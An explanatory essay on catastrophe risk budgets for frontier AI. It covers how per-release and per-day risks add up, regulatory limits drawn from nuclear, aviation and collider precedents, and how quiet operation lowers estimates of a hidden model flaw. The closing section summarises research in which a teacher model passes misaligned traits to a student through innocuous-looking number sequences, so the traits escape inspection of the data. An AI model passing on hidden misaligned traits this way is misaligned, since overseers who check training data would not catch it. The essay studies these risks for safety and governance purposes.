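# Allocating a catastrophe risk budget across time, deployments and decisions

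## What a risk budget is and how small risks add up

A catastrophe risk budget is a ceiling on the total probability of a defined catastrophe over a stated period. A society, a regulator or a company sets the ceiling and divides it among the activities that could cause the catastrophe. The purpose is to keep many small risks from adding up, unnoticed, to a large one. A one-in-10,000 chance of disaster each day becomes about a 31% chance of at least one disaster over ten years. A company that accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe from each new AI model, and releases 20 models, accepts about an 18% chance in total.

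Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A release makes a model available outside the company, while internal deployment means that the developer's own staff and systems use it.

An exposure is any act or stretch of time that carries some chance of the catastrophe, such as a training run, a release, a day of use, or a single decision by a running model. The budget limits the cumulative risk, which is the probability that the catastrophe happens at least once over the whole period.

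### From single exposures to the total

Put the exposures in order and let rᵢ stand for the probability that exposure number i causes the catastrophe, given that none of the earlier ones did. The world comes through the first exposure with probability 1 − r₁, through the first two with probability (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), and so on down the list. The cumulative risk is the remainder:

R = 1 − ∏(1 − rᵢ) = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

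If every exposure carries the same risk r, this becomes 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies this formula to human extinction, treating each century as one exposure and calling r the period risk.

Adding small risks together is accurate enough for a budget of a few per cent. For two exposures, the exact cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), which equals r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂. If each risk is 0.05%, the last term is one in four million. The error from adding grows with the total. Many small, equal risks that sum to 1% give a cumulative risk of 0.995%, while a sum of 10% gives 9.5%, 50% gives 39%, and 100% gives 63%.

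Addition also works when the releases aren't independent. Assessors rarely know the risk of the fifteenth release given that the first fourteen went well. They estimate each release separately, and if they put those estimates into the product formula, they assume that the releases are independent. However the exposures are related, the chance that at least one causes the catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. This result is called Boole's inequality or the union bound. It holds because the sum counts every possible disaster at least once, and counts some more than once, when two or more exposures would each have caused the catastrophe. The sum is exact in one case in Thorstad's model, where he splits the risk of extinction in a century into biological and non-biological parts and assumes for simplicity that the two never strike in the same century.

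The cumulative risk also cannot be lower than the risk of the single most dangerous exposure. For 20 releases at 0.05% each, the total lies between 0.05% and 1%, and where it falls in that range depends on shared causes, such as a hidden flaw common to all 20 models. A regulator who wants a guarantee will use the upper end, and will therefore sometimes refuse an activity that would have fitted within the budget. The guarantee holds however the exposures are related, but it does not protect against errors in the individual estimates, so if the assessors put every rᵢ ten times too low, the sum is also ten times too low.

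The term "risk budget" has a somewhat different use in AI research. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a system for monitoring an AI model in operation, with separate risk allowances for its datasets, hardware and models. The three allowances add up to a total budget, and a system is acceptable if its total risk stays within it, so an overrun on datasets can pass if the hardware comes in under its limit. But Banerjee and Raju measure risk as expected harm, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. On that measure, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths counts the same as a thousand certain deaths. A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe distinguishes the two, because a thousand deaths may not meet the definition of a catastrophe. The regulator also doesn't have to put a number on every kind of harm, a calibration that Banerjee and Raju acknowledge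 their method needs. The drawback is that a probability ceiling ignores differences in scale above the threshold. If the definition begins at a million deaths, a disaster that kills a million uses as much of the budget as an equally likely one that kills a billion.

### One per cent over ten years

Suppose a regulator sets a 1% ceiling on the risk of catastrophe over ten years and wants to divide it evenly among n independent exposures. Each exposure's share r must satisfy 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.01, so r = 1 − 0.99^(1/n).

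| Unit of exposure | Number in ten years | Share of each |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 10 | about 0.1% |
| Day | about 3,650 | 2.75 in a million |
| Release | 20 | 0.05% |
| Decision by a model | 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

Simple division gives 2.74 in a million for each day instead of 2.75, so the short cut errs slightly on the strict side.

The rows of the table divide the same 1% in four different ways. A regulator who allows a risk of 2.75 in a million for each day of use, plus 0.05% for each release, has allowed 2% in total. A budget can use any unit, or a mix of units, as long as each piece of risk is counted only once.

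The yearly and daily shares are examples of a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. That condition has little effect over ten years. The tenth year's 0.1% applies only if there was no catastrophe in the first nine years, and at this rate the probability of that is about 99.1%. Over long periods the effect is large, as the 1,000-year case below shows.

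When the hazard rate is constant, the average wait until the event is one divided by the rate. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses this to estimate how long people might live if medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of roughly 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). Similarly, a catastrophe with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year is on average 1,000 years away.

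The regulator does not have to divide the 1% evenly. Front-loading means using more of the budget early in the period, and back-loading means using more of it late. A front-loaded plan might allow 0.55% in the first year and 0.05% in each of the other nine, while a back-loaded plan might allow 0.05% in each of the first nine years and 0.55% in the tenth. Both plans add up to 1% and have the same cumulative risk, so a ten-year ceiling alone is not enough to choose between them. The choice has to depend on something else that changes over the decade, such as the available benefits or the state of safety research.

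### What happens when the budget is renewed

A regulator who has kept to a 1% risk ceiling for ten years may see no reason to refuse another 1% for the next ten. If successive regulators do the same, at 0.1% a year for 1,000 years, the cumulative risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. (Adding the yearly risks would give 100%, so addition is a poor approximation at this scale.) The average wait of 1,000 years is therefore a poor guide to safety, since at a constant rate the catastrophe is more likely than not to happen sooner.

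The Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change, used this same rate, putting the chance of human extinction at 0.1% a year as a reason to give less weight to the distant future. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, at this rate, humanity would survive the next 100 years with a probability of about 90%. Its chance of lasting 5,000 years would be only 0.7%, and its chance of lasting 10,000 would be below one in 22,000.

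All of these results assume a constant rate. If the budget started at 1% and halved each decade, the total would be 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which stays below 2% however long the series continues. Some writers on existential risk expect roughly this kind of decline. Thorstad calls this view the Time of Perils Hypothesis, which holds that the danger is high now but will soon drop to a permanently low level. The total risk a budget permits therefore depends on whether successors may renew the ceiling in full or have to lower it.

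Stating risk as a total instead of a yearly figure can also make a large change look small. Thorstad's example is Bostrom's earlier claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. The claim assumes a future of a billion years, or ten million centuries. Thorstad points out that the risk in each century must fall below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. Many of the writers he is answering put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, so a tiny cut in cumulative risk requires an enormous cut in the risk per century. He concludes that cumulative risk is the wrong thing to study, partly because people alive now have little control over dangers a thousand centuries away.

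That objection is much weaker against a ten-year budget, because whoever sets one can expect to influence most of the years it covers, and a yearly figure alone would hide the accumulated risk that the budget is meant to limit. Comparing risks still requires converting them to the same period. Thorstad uses a pessimistic extinction risk of 20% a century and an optimistic one of 1%. At a constant hazard rate, these are about 2.2% and 0.1% a decade. A budget of 1% over ten years is therefore nearly half the pessimistic figure and ten times the optimistic one.

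### Risks that last and risks run once

A rate per year suits state risks better than step risks. A state risk lasts as long as a state of affairs continues, while a step risk comes from the move to a new state and ends once the move is complete. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroids as a clear example of a state risk. An impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact by 2029 because there is one more year for it to happen. The total for a step risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes.

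Bostrom's later paper compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to bypass surgery for advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying on any given day, and that chance "relentlessly accumulates over time". Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but a patient who survives it can expect to live many more years. The untreated disease represents what Bostrom thinks people face without superintelligence. Part of that is background risk, the risk of catastrophe that continues whether or not the budgeted activity goes ahead. A ceiling on risk from AI does not limit background risk, though background risk may affect how long people are willing to wait before launching superintelligence.

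A risk budget needs to count state risks and step risks differently. A state risk uses up an amount of the budget equal to its hazard rate multiplied by its duration, so halving the duration halves the amount used. A step risk is counted once, when the step happens. Taking the step slowly does not in itself reduce the risk, although time spent on preparation may. Each repeated step adds its own risk, however far apart the steps are.

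A regulator who applies a daily cap to a one-time risk may forbid a step that the ten-year total permits. Suppose that a transition carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, all of it within one week. It fits within a ceiling of 1% over ten years and leaves half the budget for everything else. But a cap of 2.75 in a million a day allows only about 19 in a million a week, and the transition's risk is about 260 times that. Delaying the transition would not help unless it became safer in the meantime. A regulator who expects to allow such a step has to set aside part of the budget for it before dividing the rest among the days.

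An EA Forum post suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Bostrom also models the launch of superintelligence as a single event, but he grants that there may be no such moment, only a continuous spread of small advances and deployments into the economy. He expects his conclusions about timing to hold despite this complication, but it changes how a risk budget should record AI risk. Frontier developers release one model after another. Each release is a small step in which new abilities meet the outside world for the first time, and each day of use afterwards is another chance for something to go wrong. A release allotted a 0.05% risk might use 0.02% at launch and 0.015% in each of two years of service. Withdrawing the model after one year would avoid the second 0.015%, but the developer would already have taken the launch risk.

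## Setting the total and the period it covers

A 1% risk ceiling may be strict or lax, depending on which catastrophe it covers, whose activities count towards it and how long it lasts. A regulator has to settle those points before choosing a number, and must also decide whether a large enough benefit can justify a higher ceiling.

### Which catastrophe, and whose risk

A narrowly defined catastrophe should have a lower ceiling than a broadly defined one, because it is only part of the total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American rocket launches. The regulator used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three hazards (explosive debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the old ones.

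An AI regulator could likewise set one ceiling for every kind of catastrophe, or separate ones for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Separate ceilings keep one danger from using up the whole budget, but the regulator can't move unused budget from one danger to another. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, asks governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence".

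Assessors also need a definition they can apply. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) would like regulators to express tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to measure, they accept a probability limit on a described scenario. Their example allows at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit is only illustrative, but over ten years it would permit a 65% chance of at least one such event.

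The definition also has to include a rule about causes. Koessler and colleagues start from a legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. That test alone would include a vast number of remote effects, so they suggest that a regulator could count only direct ones. This rule would include an attack planned with a model's help but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

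Nuclear regulators in the United States limit the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. AI companies serve customers everywhere, so a ceiling on AI risk probably has to cover harm anywhere in the world. It also has to cover the whole industry. If ten companies each keep their risk to 1%, the total can reach 10%, and each new company adds to it. Campos and colleagues therefore define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems.

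Some of the dangers, such as cyberattacks, would exist without AI. For these, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit marginal risk, the risk an actor adds compared with a stated baseline. They want it measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But companies use different baselines, comparing a new model with human performance, their own previous model or competitors' models, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The paper warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the baseline moves up with each release and nobody notices the total rising. Suppose each of 20 releases adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk left by the one before. Every release would stay within a limit of 0.1 points, but the total would rise by a full point. Fixing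 the baseline at the start of the budget period avoids this.

### How long the ceiling runs

A shorter period needs a lower limit, since less can go wrong in it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a 12-month limit could miss the harm. This matters most for committed risk, where an irreversible act, such as publishing a model's weights, fixes the risk now but the harm may come later. A budget avoids this problem if it covers the acts taken during its period and counts the harm from them whenever it occurs.

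Aviation limits risk per flight-hour rather than over a fixed period, so the total risk allowed grows with traffic. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight-hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one per 114,155 plane-years, meaning years of non-stop flying. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year exactly at this limit would expect one such failure every 20 years, and a fleet twice the size would expect one every ten.

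An annual limit deals with the growth in traffic, but without an end date it does not limit the total risk. Any constant yearly risk, like a budget renewed in full every decade, eventually brings the cumulative risk close to 100%. At one in 100 million a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% only after 69 million years. That may satisfy most regulators, but the reassurance depends on the small rate and an assumed time horizon.

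Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this the centre of his case for reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he puts the risk this century at about one in six. At that rate per century, humanity would have a 48% chance of surviving four centuries and a 16% chance of surviving ten. Ord therefore expects the present period of danger to end within a handful of centuries, either because people reduce the risk or because the catastrophe happens.

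Ord also works backwards from humanity's survival to estimate the natural risk of extinction. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural risks had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each century, the chance of lasting this long would have been about two in a billion. He concludes that the natural risk is below about one in 2,000 per century. The same reasoning can't show that the risk is low for dangers that people have only recently created.

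Ord's name for the condition humanity needs to reach is existential security, where risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives two ways of meeting it: the yearly risk keeps falling indefinitely, or it is extremely low and roughly stable. The second only postpones the catastrophe, as the figure of 69 million years illustrates. The first works only if the risk falls fast enough. Humanity has some chance of lasting forever only if the risks of all future periods add up to a finite sum. A risk of 1% in the first decade that halves every decade meets this condition. One that goes 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on does not, although it too falls forever. (The difference takes a very long time to matter. After a million decades, the cumulative risk in the second case is still only about 13%.)

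Ord's argument constrains how regulators renew the ceiling, though it doesn't settle how much risk to allow in the next ten years. Someone who plans to halve the ceiling every decade and wants the total risk for all time to stay below 1% can allow only 0.5% in the first decade. Thorstad's doubt about how much control people have over distant centuries applies here too, since today's regulator can't make successors keep to a falling schedule.

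### Where the numbers have come from

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have set tolerable levels of risk mainly by looking at the risks people already accept, copying limits from other industries, or comparing costs with benefits. Most appear to have copied limits. Many now use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill 1,000 people, for which acceptable levels range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. A regulator who planned to copy one of these limits for AI would first have to choose among levels that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

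The first reported limit on a risk to all of humanity had no such precedent. Scientists at Los Alamos in the 1940s considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) recounts what the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck for an article she published in 1959. Compton said he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. An archived news report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

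Kent found no calculation behind either version. The Los Alamos analysis contains arguments that the atmosphere would not ignite, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent he thought that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large" as an estimate. Read as a limit, the number is the risk that one senior scientist was apparently willing to accept to build a weapon during a world war.

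Kent tried to derive a limit from existing policy. He considered a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which some people feared could produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Theory suggested that the risk was zero. One group of physicists also used astronomical evidence to show that it was below two in 100 million over the collider's ten years, and called this a safe bound. Kent multiplied this bound by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone was not reassuring enough.

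Kent then turned to British policy on radioactive waste, which limits the risk of an event that would typically kill about five people to one in a million per year. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger than five. If a disaster's harm rises at least in proportion to the number of deaths, a consistent policy must make the limit for a disaster that kills everyone a billion times stricter, or one in 10¹⁵ per year. Kent also considered future generations. Ten billion people at a time, each living 100 years, over the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, come to 10¹⁷ lives. That is roughly ten million times the world's population, so the limit becomes one in 10²² per year.

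Some nuclear regulators are stricter than proportionality requires. The Dutch limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is 10⁻⁵/N² per year, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be 100 times less likely. The rule wasn't written with extinction in mind, but extending it to eight billion deaths gives a limit of about 1.6 in 10²³ per year. That is stricter than Kent's lower figure, even without counting future lives.

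The leader of a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN called it "absurd" to multiply a tiny probability by the world's population. A regulator who agrees with him can instead limit each person's risk of death. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it is at least as high as the probability that it happens. A 1% ceiling on extinction over ten years, or about 0.1% a year, would therefore allow a risk to every person on Earth ten times the level that Britain considers unacceptable from a nuclear plant. To stay within the British limit, the ten-year ceiling would have to be about 0.1%. This method sets a much looser limit on smaller catastrophes. If a disaster killed a million people, the average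 person's risk of dying from it would be only one eight-thousandth of the probability that it happens.

Russell's figure for AI falls between the British limits and Kent's. In an interview with Whitworth (2025), *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he starts from an acceptable nuclear meltdown risk of one in ten million per year and reasons that the limit for extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports a similar argument from Russell with a meltdown limit of one in a million. In both versions, Russell's limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his limit for a meltdown. Kent scales the limit by the number of deaths. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, that method would lower one in ten million to about one in 80 trillion for extinction.

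Russell has also defended the number by comparing it with natural dangers. In pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar threats, and that the range people would find reasonable is about one in 100 million per year. Physicists had made much the same comparison for colliders, known as the "asteroid test". Kent rejects this test because one distressing risk does not justify adding another that people could easily avoid. He writes that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for saying that natural deaths far outnumber the ones it causes.

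| Source of the limit | Harm | Limit | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues (illustration) | Damage to critical infrastructure | 10% a year | 65% |
| British nuclear regulator, unacceptable above | Death of an individual | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| British nuclear regulator, broadly acceptable below | Death of an individual | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Compton, as reported by Kent | Global catastrophe | 3 in a million | Counted once |
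| Russell | Extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| Kent, present lives only | Extinction | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | 1 in 10¹⁴ |
| Kent, with future lives | Extinction | 1 in 10²² a year | 1 in 10²¹ |

The limits on extinction differ by a factor of more than a trillion, mainly because people disagree about how much worse it is to lose everyone than to lose a few people. All of them are far below the risks that the heads of AI companies have named. Whitworth quotes estimates of the risk of catastrophic harm from AI of 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, but gives no period for either. Russell says that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. That ratio fits a 10% risk over a century, and would be about ten times larger if the same 10% fell within a decade. If these estimates are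 roughly right, a regulator who adopts one of the limits on extinction in the table has no risk budget to divide until the risk falls below that limit.

Public opinion offers limited guidance because pollsters have mostly asked how concerned people are rather than how much risk they would accept. In a 2023 poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. The survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes questions on how likely extinction from AI is, how bad it would be, and whether to speed up, slow down or pause AI progress. Someone could give the same answers to all of these whether they would accept one chance in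 1,000 or only one in a billion. Russell's statement about what the human race would accept is therefore his own judgement. Some regulators have studied the risks people take in ordinary activities such as driving, but drivers choose their risk and benefit from the journey, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what people would accept from someone else's AI model.

### Why have a cap at all?

An expected-value reasoner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the act with the highest total. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons this way in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he observes that a 0.1% cut in the probability of extinction saves more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, releasing a model with a 0.05% chance of killing eight billion people kills four million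 in expectation, so its developer should release it only if the benefits outweigh that loss. If 20 such models all pass this test, their combined 1% risk is worth accepting, and a cap of 0.5% would lose half the benefits. If none of them passes, a cap of 1% would allow 20 releases that should not happen.

This is a good argument against a cap chosen without regard to benefits. Koessler and colleagues accept that a regulator should consider benefits when setting the limit. They read the common rule that benefits cannot excuse a risk above the limit as applying only once the limit is in use. A regulator who knew the benefits and risks of every activity could add up the risks worth taking and set the cap at that total. The cap would then permit the same activities as case-by-case weighing.

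Regulators don't have that knowledge, and attempts to approximate it have run into problems. Maritime regulators used aviation as a model, with airline revenue as the measure of benefit, to work out how much benefit should offset one death. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high. Counting benefits also doesn't consistently favour a looser or a tighter limit. Kent based his very strict limits on expected deaths, but he grants that they may be too strict if a regulator counts even a small chance that an experiment leads to a discovery that saves many future lives.

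One reason for a cap is that the people weighing the risks are competing with each other. According to Fortune (2026), Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm" but can't alone, because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes him as saying that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would stop only if everyone else agreed to stop. A company in this position keeps the profit from a release but shares the possible loss with eight billion people. If it expects its competitors to go ahead anyway, it may also conclude that its own release adds little risk. Every company can reason this way, and together they produce a total risk that none of them would have chosen.

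A common limit changes that calculation, but a cap that one company adopts alone doesn't change the race. A regulator could instead charge each company for the risk it adds, which would also make it count the harm to others. But a cap lets the regulator choose the total risk in advance, while under a charge the total depends on how much companies are willing to pay.

Another reason is that people who want to go ahead may judge the risk generously. Kent says that a second group of physicists wrote of "a comfortable margin of error" in the first version of their report on the Brookhaven collider, although their own bounds allowed up to about a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. They removed the phrase after he criticised it. A limit set beforehand prevents people from deciding what is acceptable once they know the result. But Koessler and colleagues warn that it also gives companies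 a stronger reason to produce low estimates. Because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, they recommend that, for now, risk limits should inform decisions but not settle them.

The people exposed may also have a claim that no total benefit can override. Russell asks Whitworth who gives developers the right to make humanity extinct "without asking us". An expected-value calculation allows a large gain for some people to outweigh a danger to others who never agreed to it. Safety rules do not always allow this. Koessler and colleagues list consent among the recognised grounds for accepting a risk, and note that oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter limits for places such as schools and hospitals. Eight billion people cannot each consent, and future generations cannot consent at all, which is one reason to prefer a limit set by a public regulator through a democratic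 process, as Campos and colleagues recommend, over one that each developer sets for itself.

Taken far enough, the same claim rules out any budget above zero, because nobody has the right to choose even a small risk of extinction for everyone else. Russell comes close to this when he compares advanced AI to a plane that never lands, with the whole world on board. He tells Whitworth that people should not get on "unless we are absolutely sure that everyone has done their job". But he gives a limit above zero in the same interview, and it is hard to see how he could avoid it. No assessor can show that a new technology carries exactly zero risk, and a limit of zero treats one chance in a trillion the same as one in ten. Refusing the technology may also leave people exposed to background risk, like Bostrom's heart patient who goes without surgery.

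Critics similarly complained to Kent that limits as strict as his would halt progress. He replied that nobody had shown this, and that more research before the Brookhaven experiment could almost certainly have greatly tightened the bounds on its risk. The objection to any chosen risk does hold against a developer who leaves a danger in place because the budget still has room for it. British safety policy addresses that case by requiring operators to keep reducing a risk, even when it is below the unacceptable level, until the cost of further reductions would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

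## Working out what each exposure uses up

Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a new model causes a catastrophe on its first day of use at one in 10,000. The chance that it causes one within a year, which is what counts against the budget, could then be anywhere from 0.01% to 3.6%, depending on what makes the model dangerous.

The high figure applies if independent accidents are the only danger. Each day then carries the same one-in-10,000 risk, whatever happened on earlier days, so the cumulative risk over a year is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵, or 3.6%.

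Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw. A flawed model has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe on any given day, and a sound model never causes it. The first-day risk is 1% × 1%, which is again one in 10,000. Over a year, though, the cumulative risk is 1% × (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵), or 0.97%. It can never exceed 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the model has no flaw.

The flaw is a shared cause, one unknown fact that makes many exposures all dangerous or all safe. Adding up 365 daily risks of 0.01% gives 3.65% in both cases, which is nearly right for independent accidents but almost four times too high for the hidden flaw. The sum is too high because a flawed model would, on average, cause the catastrophe on 3.65 of the 365 days, and only the first counts against the budget.

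| Time in use | Cumulative risk, independent accidents | Cumulative risk, hidden flaw | Chance of the flaw if all has been quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| 30 days | 0.30% | 0.26% | 0.74% |
| 100 days | 1.0% | 0.63% | 0.37% |
| 1 year | 3.6% | 0.97% | 0.026% |
| 2 years | 7.0% | 1.0% | 0.0007% |
| 10 years | 31% | 1.0% | Practically zero |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. Out of 10,000 such models, 100 would have the flaw. After 100 days, about 37 of the flawed models and all 9,900 sound ones would have caused no harm. A model that has caused no harm by then therefore has a 37 in 9,937 chance of being flawed, or 0.37%. Its risk for the next day is 37 in a million, down from 100 in a million on day one. If accidents are independent, the risk on day 101 is the same as on day one.

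Most of the risk from the hidden flaw comes in the first months. Half of it falls in the first 69 days, and the whole second year adds only 0.025 percentage points. Withdrawing the model after one year would therefore avoid almost no risk, whereas if accidents were independent it would avoid about 3.5 percentage points in the second year alone.

Running more copies of a model adds risk in the same way as running it for more days. If there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, and each copy of a flawed model has its own 1% daily chance of causing the catastrophe, 1,000 copies of a flawed model will almost certainly cause it on the first day. That day uses up nearly all of the 1% risk, and another 1,000 copies add almost none. If each copy instead had an independent 0.01% daily chance of causing the catastrophe by accident, 1,000 copies would carry a 9.5% risk on the first day, and the next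 copy would add nearly as much risk as the first.

Each new model that has its own unknown flaw uses up more of the budget. If a developer releases 20 models, each with a separate 1% chance of a flaw, the total risk reaches about 18% once all of them have been in use for a year or so. If either all 20 share the same flaw or none has it, the total stays at 1%. An assessor should therefore count the risk from hidden flaws once per model and the risk from independent accidents in proportion to use. Most models probably carry some of each risk, so the assessor should add the two.

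### How much a quiet period proves

Assessors rarely know how quickly a flawed model would do harm, which determines how much a period without a catastrophe should lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 10% and a flawed model has a 0.1% daily chance of causing the catastrophe. The first-day risk is 0.01%, but the risk over a year is 3.1%, and 100 days without a catastrophe lower the chance of a flaw only to 9.1%. Now suppose the chance of a flaw is 0.01% and a flawed model is certain to cause the catastrophe on the first day. The first-day risk is the same, but one day without a catastrophe rules out the flaw, so the risk over the year is also 0.01%.

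Safety engineers use the same mathematics. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the chance of getting through n flights without a software failure as

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

where p is the probability that the software has no dangerous fault and q is the chance of failure on each flight if it has one. The first term doesn't depend on n, so a high p protects even a very long period of use. They think this explains how regulators can certify an airliner at all. The rule is that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the life of the whole type, which may mean 100 million to a billion flights, but test pilots might fly only 1,000 before certification. Rushby and his co-authors argue that certifiers initially need confidence only in, say, the first six months of a small fleet. Those months, if quiet, then support the next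 six with a larger one.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) avoids having to guess q by assuming whichever value makes the prediction worst. If a system has a 90% chance of having no fault, a quiet period of any length supports 94% confidence that a further period five times as long will also be quiet. By the same method, if a model has a 1% chance of a flaw, then after 100 quiet days the risk in the next 100 is at most about 0.25%, however quickly or slowly a flawed model would do harm.

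These periods measure use rather than calendar time. Bishop and his co-authors show that with a fleet of constant size, one quiet year can support confidence in the next five. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, the same year supports only about another year and a half, because the larger fleet makes the same number of trips much sooner. AI use can grow far faster than a fleet of vehicles. If a model's traffic rises tenfold, 100 quiet days at the old level cover only as much use as ten days at the new one.

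Learning from quiet operation also uses up the risk budget. By day 100, the hidden-flaw model has used 0.63% of it. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't change the risk that people ran, though the knowledge may help in timing later releases. A short record can't make up for a poor initial estimate. Bishop and colleagues point out that confidence about a future much longer than the past has to rest mainly on what the assessor knew beforehand. They give two examples of carefully developed systems that had serious flaws. The early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

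### Flaws that pass to the next model

Developers often build a new model from an old one, or train it on text that the old one wrote, so the two may share a flaw. Suppose a successor has any flaw its predecessor had, plus a separate 0.5% chance of a new one. If the predecessor has run for a year without incident, the chance of an inherited flaw has fallen to 0.026%, and the successor should count as about 0.53% against the risk budget. A model built from scratch with a 1% chance of a flaw would use nearly twice as much. Inheritance can thus reduce how much of the budget a successor uses, provided that the predecessor's work would have revealed the flaw.

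A flaw can pass between models through data that look harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls or broadly misaligned behaviour, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers picked up the trait. Someone checking the training data for signs of misalignment would have seen only numbers. The student's trait may also differ somewhat from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show related traits, so a test for the teacher's exact flaw could miss the student's version.

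It is less clear how often this happens outside experiments. In an earlier summary of their work, *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and his co-authors say that the effect occurs only when teacher and student are trained from the same base model. Nature Asia notes that the traits in the study were simple and the mechanism unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. But it also acknowledges that the effect appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, for which OpenAI does not disclose the fine-tuning method.

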